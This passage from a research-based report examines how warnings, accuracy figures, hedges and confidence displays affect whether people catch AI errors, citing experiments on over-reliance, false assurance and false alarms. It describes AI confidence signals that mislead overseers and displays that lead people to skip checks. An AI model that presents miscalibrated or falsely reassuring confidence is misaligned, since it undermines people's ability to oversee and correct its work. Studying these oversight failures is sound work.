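| 20% | No | 22% | −5 | 26% |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | +0.4 | 25% |
| 40% | No | 24% | −2 | 38% |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | +2 | 44% |
| 60% | No | 25% | +10 | 48% |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | +10 | 46% |

When people weren't told the AI's accuracy, the worst AI made them significantly less accurate than they had been on their own. Disclosing its accuracy removed this drop. The two groups still ended with almost the same accuracy, 26% and 25%, because the people who were told had made poorer initial guesses.

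Participants who did not know the AI's accuracy expected it to be right about 60% of the time, whatever its actual accuracy. That explains why disclosing the accuracy reduced switching to the two less accurate AIs but made no significant difference with the best one, which performed as people expected. Stating the accuracy helps most when people overestimate the system, and makes little difference when their estimate is already about right.

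Even when people were told the AI's accuracy rate, they used it poorly. Those with the 60% AI scored 46%, though they would have scored 60% by accepting all its guesses. The 20% AI was wrong so often that its guess was a useful clue to who was lying. Ruling out its choice and picking one of the other two contestants at random would have given an average score of 40%. People who knew its accuracy scored 25%, and in 14% of cases they still switched from their own guess to the AI's.

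The Deusto researchers argue that giving an AI's error rate works better than giving its accuracy rate. Their students followed less wrong advice after reading "20% wrong" than after "80% correct", but the difference was far from statistically significant. Earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, found that either wording made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations, with no difference between the two. Stating the error rate takes no extra effort and is a sensible default, but there is stronger evidence for giving some figure than for giving it as an error rate.

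Errors can also be concentrated in one kind of case, which an overall rate doesn't show. The Deusto AI erred on about 17% of samples, getting every sample of one kind wrong and all the others right. A warning that it was wrong on samples with a narrow majority of light cells would have told the students exactly which recommendations to ignore. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites research in which descriptions of where a system tends to fail improved error detection in three areas. Such a description still falls short of a hedge on a single answer, but people can write it from test results even when the system cannot judge its own answers.

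Explaining why an AI makes mistakes can lead people to trust it too much, a risk that automation researchers identified long before chatbots. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. Students who saw the aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable, unless they knew why it might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted. People may excuse errors more easily once they understand the cause, even if the explanation does not help them recognise when the aid is wrong. A notice that explains why an AI errs should therefore also include how often or in which cases it does so.

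### When the notice becomes familiar

People tend to stop responding to something that appears repeatedly without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. They seem likely to habituate to a permanent warning under a chat box, but researchers do not appear to have tested this directly by following chatbot users over weeks. The Deusto experiments lasted about 15 minutes. In the third, both warned and unwarned people made more errors in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first. The warning's effect may have faded, or people may have come to trust advice that was usually right.

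Kelley and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in users' self-reports. About 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least sometimes, but some had checked at first and stopped after finding the answers reliable. A test of habituation has to separate boredom with the notice from experience with good answers. It could do this by keeping the AI's accuracy constant and comparing a permanent notice with one whose wording or position changes.

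People also dislike permanent warnings. In the survey, respondents marked phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. "AI can make mistakes" received 1.5 helpful marks for each unhelpful one, and "Verify the results" received 4. Kelley and colleagues advise against repeating vague warnings at every prompt, except perhaps for new users, and recommend telling people how to check. Three of the five researchers work at Google, which has a commercial interest in notices that users like, and a disliked notice might still work. But several respondents asked how to check and how often the AI is wrong, and the usual notice doesn't include this information.

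### No notice, a vague notice or an error rate

Developers have been dropping one kind of general warning, the medical disclaimer, from AI answers. Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* describes research led by Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford, which found that these disclaimers declined significantly between 2022 and 2025. According to eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*, about 1% of the 2025 answers to health questions still said that the system was not qualified to give medical guidance. Daneshjou and colleagues fear that people will overestimate answers without such a statement. That is plausible, but the trial of ChatGPT's notice gives little reason to think that restoring a general warning would change much.

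An error rate is more useful than either silence or a vague notice because an overseer can use it to decide whether to check. Checking is worth the time when

error rate × share of errors the check finds × minutes lost to a missed error > minutes the check takes

Suppose checking an answer takes 5 minutes and a missed error wastes 600 minutes. If the check always finds the error, it saves time on average when more than about 1 in 120 answers is wrong. If it finds only 30% of errors, it saves time when more than about 1 in 36 is wrong. For a draft email in which a mistake wastes 10 minutes, the same check saves time only if more than half the drafts contain a mistake, even if it catches every one.

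The organisation has to measure the error rate on its own work. A vendor's benchmark figure may be far too low for a surgery's handwritten letters, and it will go out of date when the vendor changes the model. A low average can also discourage checks on the few kinds of output that often go wrong, so it is better to give separate rates for, say, drug doses and diagnoses. The organisation also needs to keep auditing a sample of outputs to find out when the rates are no longer accurate.

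A vague notice is still defensible when the error rate has not been measured. It may prevent some errors that people can spot themselves, particularly if it appears just before the task and tells them what to compare with what. It should not count as a safeguard on its own, and it can do harm if the organisation uses it to shift blame for errors onto users.

A notice has failed if people can recall it but check the AI's work no more often than people who never saw it. Researchers can test this by asking people at the end of a session what the notice said and comparing how often each group opened the source or ran the code. Poor recall suggests that the notice is badly placed or too familiar, which a designer can try to fix. If people remember the notice well and still don't check, larger type is unlikely to help, and the designer should find out whether they have the time and means to check.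 In the third Deusto experiment, 85% of the people who used the AI and had been warned said they had noticed errors in its recommendations. They estimated its error rate at about 20%, which was close to the actual rate, but the group still followed about a third of its wrong advice.

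## Expressing doubt about a particular answer

A hedge, unlike a general notice, can direct overseers to a particular answer. Its designer has to choose who expresses the doubt, how strongly, whether in words or numbers, and whether it covers the whole answer or a single step or word. In experiments, these choices have changed how often people accept wrong answers and how often they check, though not always for the better.

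### "I'm not sure" or "it's not clear"

Much of the later research on hedged AI answers builds on *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with links to sources. The researchers chose the questions so that four of the eight AI answers were wrong. One of the three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). Everyone could search the web.

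The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. Participants would have gained nothing by rejecting every hedged answer, so any improvement had to come from thinking harder or looking things up.

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answer | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
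| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

All three changes were statistically significant with the first-person hedge, and none were with the impersonal hedge. But the two wordings did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than no hedge, but only weak evidence that it works better than "it's not clear".

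In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The last column of the next table shows d′ calculated from their estimates. These values are approximate because the estimates come from separately fitted models.

| Answers | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.8 |
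| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, other answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.3 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.9 |
| Impersonal group, other answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.2 |

People who saw first-person hedges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw no hedges. The improvement was about the same whether or not a particular answer was hedged, so the hedges seem to have made people more careful throughout. Automation research would predict the opposite, that people accept whatever the system has not flagged. People who saw impersonal hedges rejected more of the hedged answers, right and wrong alike, but accepted unhedged wrong answers as often as people who saw no hedges.

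Participants' explanations suggest a reason. Asked why the system had expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group attributed it to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often thought that the question was hard or the sources conflicted (51.5% against 41.3%). Someone who attributes the uncertainty to the AI, rather than to the question, has a reason to doubt all its answers and not just that one. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the difference between hedged and unhedged answers may be partly due to chance.

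Even with the better hedge, people with the AI did no better than people without it, and they took longer on each question (2.1 minutes against 1.6). The AI was wrong half the time, so suspicion was often justified. With a system that is usually right, the same hedges would mostly accompany correct answers, and any rejections they caused would do more harm. The first-person hedge also made people less willing to use the system. Companies that sell the system may dislike that, and employees may switch to a tool that sounds more certain.

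### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Hedges can tell people which answers to doubt only if they follow some signal of when the model is likely to be wrong. Hedges placed at random can only make people more careful. Language models provide such a signal because they give each possible next word a probability. Researchers can use these probabilities to calculate how confident a model is in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches the reader. They had 301 people read AI answers to exam or trivia questions, with the AI's explanations, and estimate the chance that each answer was right.

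The researchers used two measures. Calibration error sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|

If people average 90% confidence in a band of answers and 60% of those answers are right, the gap for that band is 30 percentage points. The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

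The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, and on the exam questions they were also far too confident. The explanations left out most of the useful information in the models' calculations about which answers to doubt.

In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models open each answer with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were more confident in an answer when the opening expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations made them no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (AUC 0.54 with long explanations, 0.57 with none). Explaining a doubt at length may therefore undo part of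 its effect on readers' confidence.

Participants in these experiments saw each wording regardless of how confident the model was. The researchers afterwards kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In these judgments, people's confidence was better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones significantly better than with ordinary explanations. This selection simulates a system that hedges honestly, but no participant used such a system. People who did use one might learn to take its hedges seriously, or might stop reading them.

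When the wording matched the model's confidence, participants judged the AI better, but those who also had to answer the exam questions themselves did not answer them any better. Over all these questions, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They had only their own knowledge to rely on, and the questions were too hard for them. The hedges helped them notice doubtful answers, but they had no way to check or correct those answers. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which may be why hedges improved their answers.

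### What people think a percentage means

A percentage looks more exact than "somewhat sure", but readers need to know what it measures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight regular AI users mock-ups of a chatbot that labelled its answers with high or low confidence or with a figure such as 85%. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during one interview. One participant thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Eight people are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but a user who interprets the label as this participant did will check less, even when the label is wrong.

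In the team's experiment with 5,151 people, labels, percentages and worded hedges had only small effects on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed. These effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. The experiment did not measure whether people caught errors, so it gives no reason to prefer words to numbers for oversight.

Explaining the reasons for an AI's doubt may add little. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. It found no difference between the groups in how confident people were in their decisions or how far they said they relied on the AI. Participants were more confident when the AI was more certain, so they had noticed its level of certainty.

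### Highlighting doubtful words

A long answer may contain one bad claim among twenty good ones, and a single hedge at the top does not help the reader find it. Some designers therefore highlight words the model gave a low probability. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared this with two other ways of reducing over-reliance. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered once alone and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers made some of the advice good and some bad.

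One group saw the advice unchanged. For a second, the researchers added a fixed sentence asking people to verify the information. A third saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth got an argument that left them to work out the answer. The rates below cover only logic questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
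|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Fixed request to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting significantly reduced over-reliance, but people who saw it also seemed to follow less of the right advice, and d′ hardly rose. Bo and colleagues judged each version by the ratio of the first column to the second, and only the fixed request to verify significantly improved that ratio.

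It is surprising that a general notice did better than a specific one, and the result deserves some caution. The researchers made 36 comparisons without correcting for the number of them, and this result did not recur with the jars. It is safer to conclude that highlighting had no clear advantage over a plain sentence that takes no effort to produce. People who saw highlighted advice also took longer to use it, and rated it less accurate and less helpful than did people who saw the advice unchanged.

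The problem may be what the highlighting marked. The stronger red appeared on words with a log probability below −1, or less than about a 37% chance. A word's probability may be low because the model is unsure of a fact, or because several other words would have worked equally well. "Large" could turn red in a sentence where "big" and "sizeable" were just as likely. Bo and colleagues did not tell participants how they had chosen the words and asked them not to consult outside sources, so a red word gave people a reason to worry but nothing they could look up. Warren and colleagues cite more encouraging research in which programmers finished faster when highlights marked something they could act on, the code they were likely to edit.

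### Doubt about the whole answer, each step or each word

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could click links in the answer or search Google in a panel beside it, and the software recorded whether they did.

A quarter of the participants saw no sign of the AI's uncertainty. Another quarter saw one bar showing its uncertainty about the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram of the answer's central claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty percentage on each part. The last group saw individual words shaded in red according to their probability, and could hover over a word for the exact figure. The table gives the researchers' estimates for each group. An asterisk marks a significant difference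 from the first group.

| | No doubts | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | no significant change | 31.8%* | no significant change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | no significant change | 24.7%* | no significant change |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |

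None of the displays made people reliably more or less accurate. The study was large enough to detect a doubling of the odds of a correct answer, so it could have missed a modest gain or loss.

Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, and simple arithmetic shows which answers they accepted. Because exactly half the AI's answers were right,

share of right answers accepted = agreement + accuracy − 50%

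share of wrong answers accepted = agreement − accuracy + 50%

When no words were shaded to show doubt, people accepted about 83% of right answers and 52% of wrong ones. With shading, they accepted about 88% and 58%. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, barely changed, from 0.92 to 0.96. People became more willing to accept answers in general, but no better at spotting the wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured them. That would make sense if most of a wrong answer was unshaded, since readers could assume the AI was sure of the unshaded text.

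Bo and colleagues' highlighting made people more reluctant to rely on the AI's answers, but this shading had the opposite effect. The studies differed in their tasks and in the amount of red shown, which people could adjust in this study. Neither experiment gives designers much reason to expect that colouring words will help people find errors.

### How a detailed doubt can replace a check

People who saw a doubt on each step agreed with the AI about as often as people who saw none, but they checked much less. They also reported relying on the AI's answer more often (74.3% of the time compared with 67.5%). Twelve of them said they had not verified the answers, compared with five in the whole-answer group and four in the word group. One explained that the AI tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

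Villavicencio and colleagues think that participants treated the diagram as a form of checking. It gave arguments on both sides, each with a percentage, and weighing them takes effort and feels like scrutiny. But the model that produced the answer also produced the arguments and percentages. If a model is wrong about which patients a drug is dangerous for, it may repeat the mistake in a supporting argument and rate that argument as sound. A reader can compare the percentages carefully and still not see the fact that would expose the error.

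The same thing could happen in a doctor's surgery. Suppose Annie, the tool that invented a diabetes diagnosis for a healthy patient, had presented the diagnosis with an uncertainty of 15% and two supporting reasons. A reviewer might have spent a minute deciding whether the reasons were convincing and felt they had reviewed the diagnosis, without opening the hospital's letter and seeing that it did not mention diabetes.

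The result should be interpreted cautiously. Besides differing in its level of detail, the step-by-step display was the only one to give arguments against the answer and show them in a diagram. Its users also checked less often when the AI was right than when it was wrong, a difference not found among people who saw no doubts. Some of the checks that users of the display skipped may therefore have been unnecessary, and accuracy did not measurably decline.

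However, checking did not help much on these questions. The researchers had chosen them to be hard to look up, and one participant who reported verifying carefully still got half of them wrong. Skipping a check would do more harm where one look at the source would give the answer, as with a hospital letter or a failing program. A display that reduces checking by this much needs to be tested on the task people will use it for.

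### Hedges in everyday conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how people respond to AI answers to their own questions, rather than to questions chosen by experimenters. They analysed 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of conversations, each exchange consisting of an AI response and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model sorted these replies into three kinds: *checking* (asking for a source, a reason or confirmation, such as "Are you sure?"), *challenging* (disputing the answer or offering a correction) and *accepting* (carrying on without checking or challenging).

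Users checked or challenged responses 28.7% of the time. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after responses with uncertain language than after other responses, adjusting for topic, AI system, response length and other factors. The ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher, and the ratio of checking to challenging was 6% higher (95% confidence interval 2% to 10%).

This tendency was stronger, at 1.26, in conversations that began with a request for technical help, where users were somewhat more likely to check a hedged response and less likely to challenge it. A programmer who reads "this may depend on your version", for example, has an obvious question to ask next. In general, though, predicting what the user would do from all the features of a response worked barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.551.

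These figures describe which messages follow which responses, but they don't show that hedges cause checking. AI systems probably hedge more on difficult questions, and users may query those answers even without a hedge. The researchers' adjustments for topic and length can't rule this out, because questions on the same topic may differ greatly in difficulty.

Conversation logs also leave out most oversight. They do not record whether a user clicked a source, ran the code or asked a colleague. A user who did any of these and then typed "thanks, next question" counts as having accepted the answer. Biswas and Lin could include only responses that got a reply, so their data omit anyone who read a hedge, closed the window and looked the matter up elsewhere. They also did not know which answers were right, so an extra challenge might be a caught error or a needless objection.

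Even the checking that the logs record is weak, because the user is asking the AI to confirm its own answer. An outside source would be better evidence, but users who doubted an answer usually had to find a source themselves. About 32% of the responses appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address.

### Wording a doubt and giving people a way to check it

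The hedges that improved people's answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment were short, came at the start of the response and were in the first person. This wording is a reasonable default when the doubt is about the system's own ability. When the sources conflict or nobody knows the answer, "I'm not sure" is misleading, and the system should say so instead. Kim and colleagues also warn against using the first person to express confidence, because it may strengthen unjustified reassurance as much as it strengthens a warning, so "I'm sure" has little use in a system that people are meant to check.

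Two or three levels of doubt are probably enough, if each matches a measured difference in how often the answers are wrong. A percentage needs to come with an explanation of what it counts. "About 3 in 10 of the diagnoses I mark like this are wrong" is longer than "70% confidence", but it can't be read as meaning that the AI has already verified the answer.

An AI system should attach its doubt to something a person can check, usually a claim rather than a single word or the whole answer, and should suggest a way to check it. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested U-Lens, a tool built on this idea. Eighteen people reviewed long AI-written texts before passing them to an imaginary teammate, and could make only five checks on each text. In one condition, every sentence had a label rating its support as low, medium or high. In the other, U-Lens marked particular claims, ranked them, explained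 what might be wrong with each and suggested a way to check it.

People spent an average of 1.75 of their five checks on correct statements when they used plain labels, but only 0.13 when they used U-Lens. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 with U-Lens, and ten of the 18 participants said it helped them work out what to ask or look for. Once they had checked a statement, they judged it correctly 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference too uncertain to count as an improvement. The study was small and can't show how much of the benefit came from the suggested checks and how much from the ranking. Some participants read the unmarked text less carefully, and one said they would never verify a sentence the tool had not marked.

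A good suggestion identifies something outside the model for the overseer to consult, such as the original letter, a test or a colleague, and specifies what to compare. The examples below are invented.

| Vague doubt | Doubt with a check |
|---|---|
| "This summary may contain errors." | "I'm not sure the dose is 50 mg, because the scan is blurred. Compare it with the medication list on page 2." |
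| "Confidence: 70%." | "About 3 in 10 of the dates I mark like this are wrong. The contract gives the date above the signatures." |
| "This function might not work in all cases." | "I haven't tested this on an empty file. Run it on one. It should return zero." |
| "It's unclear whether this drug is safe for her." | "The two guidelines I found disagree. Ask the pharmacist before you prescribe it." |

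Checks like these are quicker and more likely to find an error if there is one, so they are worth an overseer's time on more answers. In the earlier example, where an error wastes 600 minutes, a 5-minute check that finds 30% of errors saves time only if more than about 1 answer in 36 is wrong. If the hedge names the page, so that the check takes 1 minute and finds 90% of errors, it saves time if more than 1 in 540 is wrong.

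Sometimes the overseer cannot practically check an answer, because the source is missing or they lack the knowledge to use it. A hedge then leaves them like Steyvers and colleagues' participants, who could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better one. In such cases the system should leave the field blank or pass the question to someone who can answer it.

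## The cost of doubts placed on the wrong answers

An overseer may waste time on a correct answer or throw it out because the system hedged it, and may assume a wrong answer is sound because the system didn't hedge it. Better wording of the hedges cannot prevent either harm, because both depend on which answers the system hedges.

### Precision and recall

The *precision* of a system's hedges is the share of hedged answers that are wrong. Their *recall* is the share of wrong answers that the system hedges. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 summaries and hedges 200 of them, and 50 of the 1,000 contain an error.

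| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Not hedged | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 200 summaries the system hedges, 30 are wrong, a precision of 15%. Those 30 are 60% of the 50 wrong summaries, which is the recall. The system also hedges 170 of the 950 right summaries, a false-hedge rate of 18%. Placing 200 hedges at random would cover only about ten errors, a precision of 5%, so the system's hedges are three times as precise as chance. Someone with time to check only a fifth of the summaries would do well to check the hedged ones.

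Precision means little without the overall error rate, because it rises and falls with it:

precision = recall × error rate / [recall × error rate + false-hedge rate × (1 − error rate)]

If recall and the false-hedge rate stayed the same, precision would be 77% with half the summaries wrong and about 3% with one in a hundred wrong. A test set with far more errors than real use therefore makes hedges look much more precise than they will be in practice.

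A system can easily raise its recall by hedging more answers, but this usually lowers its precision. A system that hedged every answer would have a recall of 100%, and its hedges would amount to a general warning.

### Accurate and inaccurate hedges in a puzzle task

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports an experiment that varied where a hedge appeared but not its wording. It used recordings of a game in which a person, the Helper, sees a pattern of four puzzle pieces and tells an AI which pieces to place where. The AI can see 24 pieces, many of them alike, but not the pattern. In these recordings the Helper could not see the AI's board. If the Helper asked for the pink spiral and there were two, the AI might take the wrong one and report the move in the Helper's own words, so the Helper could not notice the mistake.

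The researchers had 210 people in the UK read such games up to one of the AI's moves and judge it as if they were the Helper. For each move, participants estimated how likely the AI was to have taken the intended piece and rated how confident it sounded. They then chose to accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain it, or give a more specific instruction. Their choices did not affect the game, so the experiment measured what people intended to do, not whether they would catch errors while playing. The AI, GPT-4.1, had taken the intended piece in about 36% of these moves.

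Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves:

- the AI's usual message;
- the message with a precise description of the piece it had taken;
- the description, with a hedge that the researchers added to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones;
- the description, with the same hedge added wherever the model's own uncertainty was high;
- the usual message with a view of the board.

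To measure the model's uncertainty, the researchers separately asked it to divide 100% probability among the 24 pieces. They hedged a move when the probability was spread widely enough, and set the threshold so that hedges would be about as frequent as errors across all the recorded games. The last column below shows d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, calculated from each group's average acceptance rates.

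| Version | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 |
| Precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 |
| Description, hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 |
| Description, hedges placed by the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 |
| Usual message and visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 |

People who saw only the usual message could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The description helped considerably. The AI sounded as confident as before, but people could compare the piece it named with the one the Helper had asked for. Hedges placed only on wrong moves cut acceptance of errors by another 21 points (p = 0.049), and these participants did about as well as people who could see the board. The researchers used the answer key to place these hedges, which no real system could do.

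When the model's uncertainty determined where the hedges went, most of their benefit disappeared. These hedges made the AI sound just as unsure to people as accurate hedges did, but people who saw them were significantly worse at telling its right moves from its wrong ones. They also seemed to do worse than people who saw descriptions without hedges, but that difference was not significant. The experiment is good evidence that badly placed hedges lose the benefit of accurate ones, but only suggestive evidence that they are worse than no hedges.

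In this experiment, 69% of the moves the model hedged on were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. The model's uncertainty had an AUC of 0.5, so it was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones.

Participants also rated how smooth the interaction was. The usual message scored 4.1 out of 5, accurate hedges 3.3 and the visible board 3.0. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the usual message, even though people accepted the most errors with it.

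### Errors without a hedge

The averages don't show what happened to the moves the model failed to hedge. The next table compares people who saw the model's hedges with people who saw only descriptions of the same moves.

| Kind of move | Accepted with description only | Accepted with the model's hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged by the model | 57% | 41% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Right, hedged by the model | 87% | 49% |
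| Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

Acceptance of unhedged errors rose by 6 points. This is the pattern expected from *false assurance*, in which people take the lack of a hedge as a sign that an answer is sound. But the difference is small and only descriptive, and even the 16-point fall in acceptance of hedged errors was not statistically significant.

If the two effects are real, they imply a minimum recall. Hedging reduces the number of errors that people accept only if the fall on hedged errors outweighs the rise on the others:

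16 × recall > 6 × (1 − recall)

Hedging would reduce the number of errors that get through only if the model hedges more than 27% of its errors. Below that, more errors would get through than without hedges. The group averages suggest that the model hedged a little over half of the wrong moves, well above the minimum, but it also seems to have hedged about half of the right ones.

Other results suggest that hedges don't always lead people to accept more unhedged errors. In the group with accurate hedges, acceptance of unhedged errors fell from 51% to 37%. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, first-person hedges also seemed to make people more careful with unhedged answers, while impersonal hedges left acceptance of unhedged errors unchanged. Each hedge in the puzzle task came with a description that people could compare with the instruction, so perhaps accurate hedges taught them that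 the AI often took the wrong piece. The experiment did not test this explanation.

The best evidence for false assurance comes from fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argue that when some headlines carry a warning, even a perfectly rational reader would believe the unmarked ones more, including false ones, because some of them may have passed a check.

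In an experiment with 5,271 people, one group saw a small "disputed" label on half the false headlines, and another group saw no labels. On a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate), the group without labels gave false headlines an average rating of 0.220. The group with labels gave the labelled false headlines an average of 0.187 and the unlabelled ones 0.229. The rise for unlabelled headlines was tiny but statistically reliable, and about a third as large as the drop for labelled ones.

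In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw a blunter warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across three-quarters of the false headlines. Another group saw this warning and also "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines.

| False headlines | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No stamps on any headline | 29.8% |
| Stamped "FALSE" | 16.1% |
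| Unstamped, while others had "FALSE" | 36.2% |
| Unstamped, while others had "FALSE" or "TRUE" | 26.9% |

The stamps still did more good than harm. Across stamped and unstamped headlines, people would have shared about 21% of the false ones, down from 30%. On these figures, the stamps reduce sharing if they cover more than about 32% of false headlines. That threshold is close to the 27% from the puzzle task, but this may be a coincidence because the puzzle estimate is so uncertain.

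People were partly right to trust the unstamped headlines more. Half of the headlines were false, but only one in five of the unstamped ones was. Similarly, 5% of the 1,000 invented summaries contain an error, but only 2.5% of the unhedged ones do. A reader should therefore trust an unhedged summary slightly more, and the harm comes from trusting it much more. In the headline experiment, 38% of the people who saw only "FALSE" stamps thought that every unstamped headline had passed a fact-check, although they had been told in the instructions that some were unchecked.

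Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the effect, and the share of people with that belief fell to 16%. But people also became less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp (35%, compared with about 41% when there were no stamps). An AI system could do the same by marking the claims that have passed a check, so that readers know the unmarked ones are unchecked. The mark should record a check by something other than the model, such as a program that has matched the dose in a summary to the dose in the original letter. If the mark instead reflects the model's own confidence, it will give readers more false assurance than a missing hedge does.

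### False alarms

In the puzzle task, inaccurate hedges did the most damage when they were attached to correct moves. People accepted 87% of those moves when they saw only the description, but 49% when the model also said it wasn't sure. This comparison rests on just 13 moves, and the researchers did not test it for significance, but the drop is much larger than the change in acceptance of unhedged errors.

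False alarms may also do harm later, because people tend to ignore even justified alarms after too many false ones (the *cry wolf* effect). The puzzle task offers only a hint of this. Accurate hedges lowered acceptance of the errors they marked by 25 points, and the model's hedges lowered it by 16, although people thought the AI sounded equally unsure in both cases. People may have noticed that some of the model's hedges were groundless and begun to discount them all. But the two sets of hedges covered different errors, and nobody told participants which moves were right, so the difference may have a different cause.

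People who stop believing a system's hedges will go back to accepting the correct answers it hedges, so a system that often hedges correct answers may seem to become less disruptive as its users get used to it. But they will also go back to accepting the errors it hedges. A test has to measure how often users accept correct answers and how often they accept errors, both early and late in the session, to distinguish users who have learned to interpret the hedges from users who have learned to ignore them.

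### Learning to reinterpret an AI's confidence

Experience can also make people better at interpreting an AI's confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgment of which colour had more dots and its confidence in that judgment. Participants said whether the AI was right, then immediately saw the correct answer. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right in half of the 50 rounds.

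Some participants had an AI whose confidence matched its accuracy. For others, the researchers raised or lowered the AI's confidence, or reversed it so that the AI was more often right when it sounded unsure.

| AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI became far better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. At first, they judged 62% of its wrong answers to be correct. By the last ten rounds, they judged only 19% of them correct, and they recognised 92% of its right answers.

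Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two numbers, baseline trust *b* and sensitivity *w*:

log-odds of the accuracy people perceive = *b* + *w* × log-odds of the stated confidence

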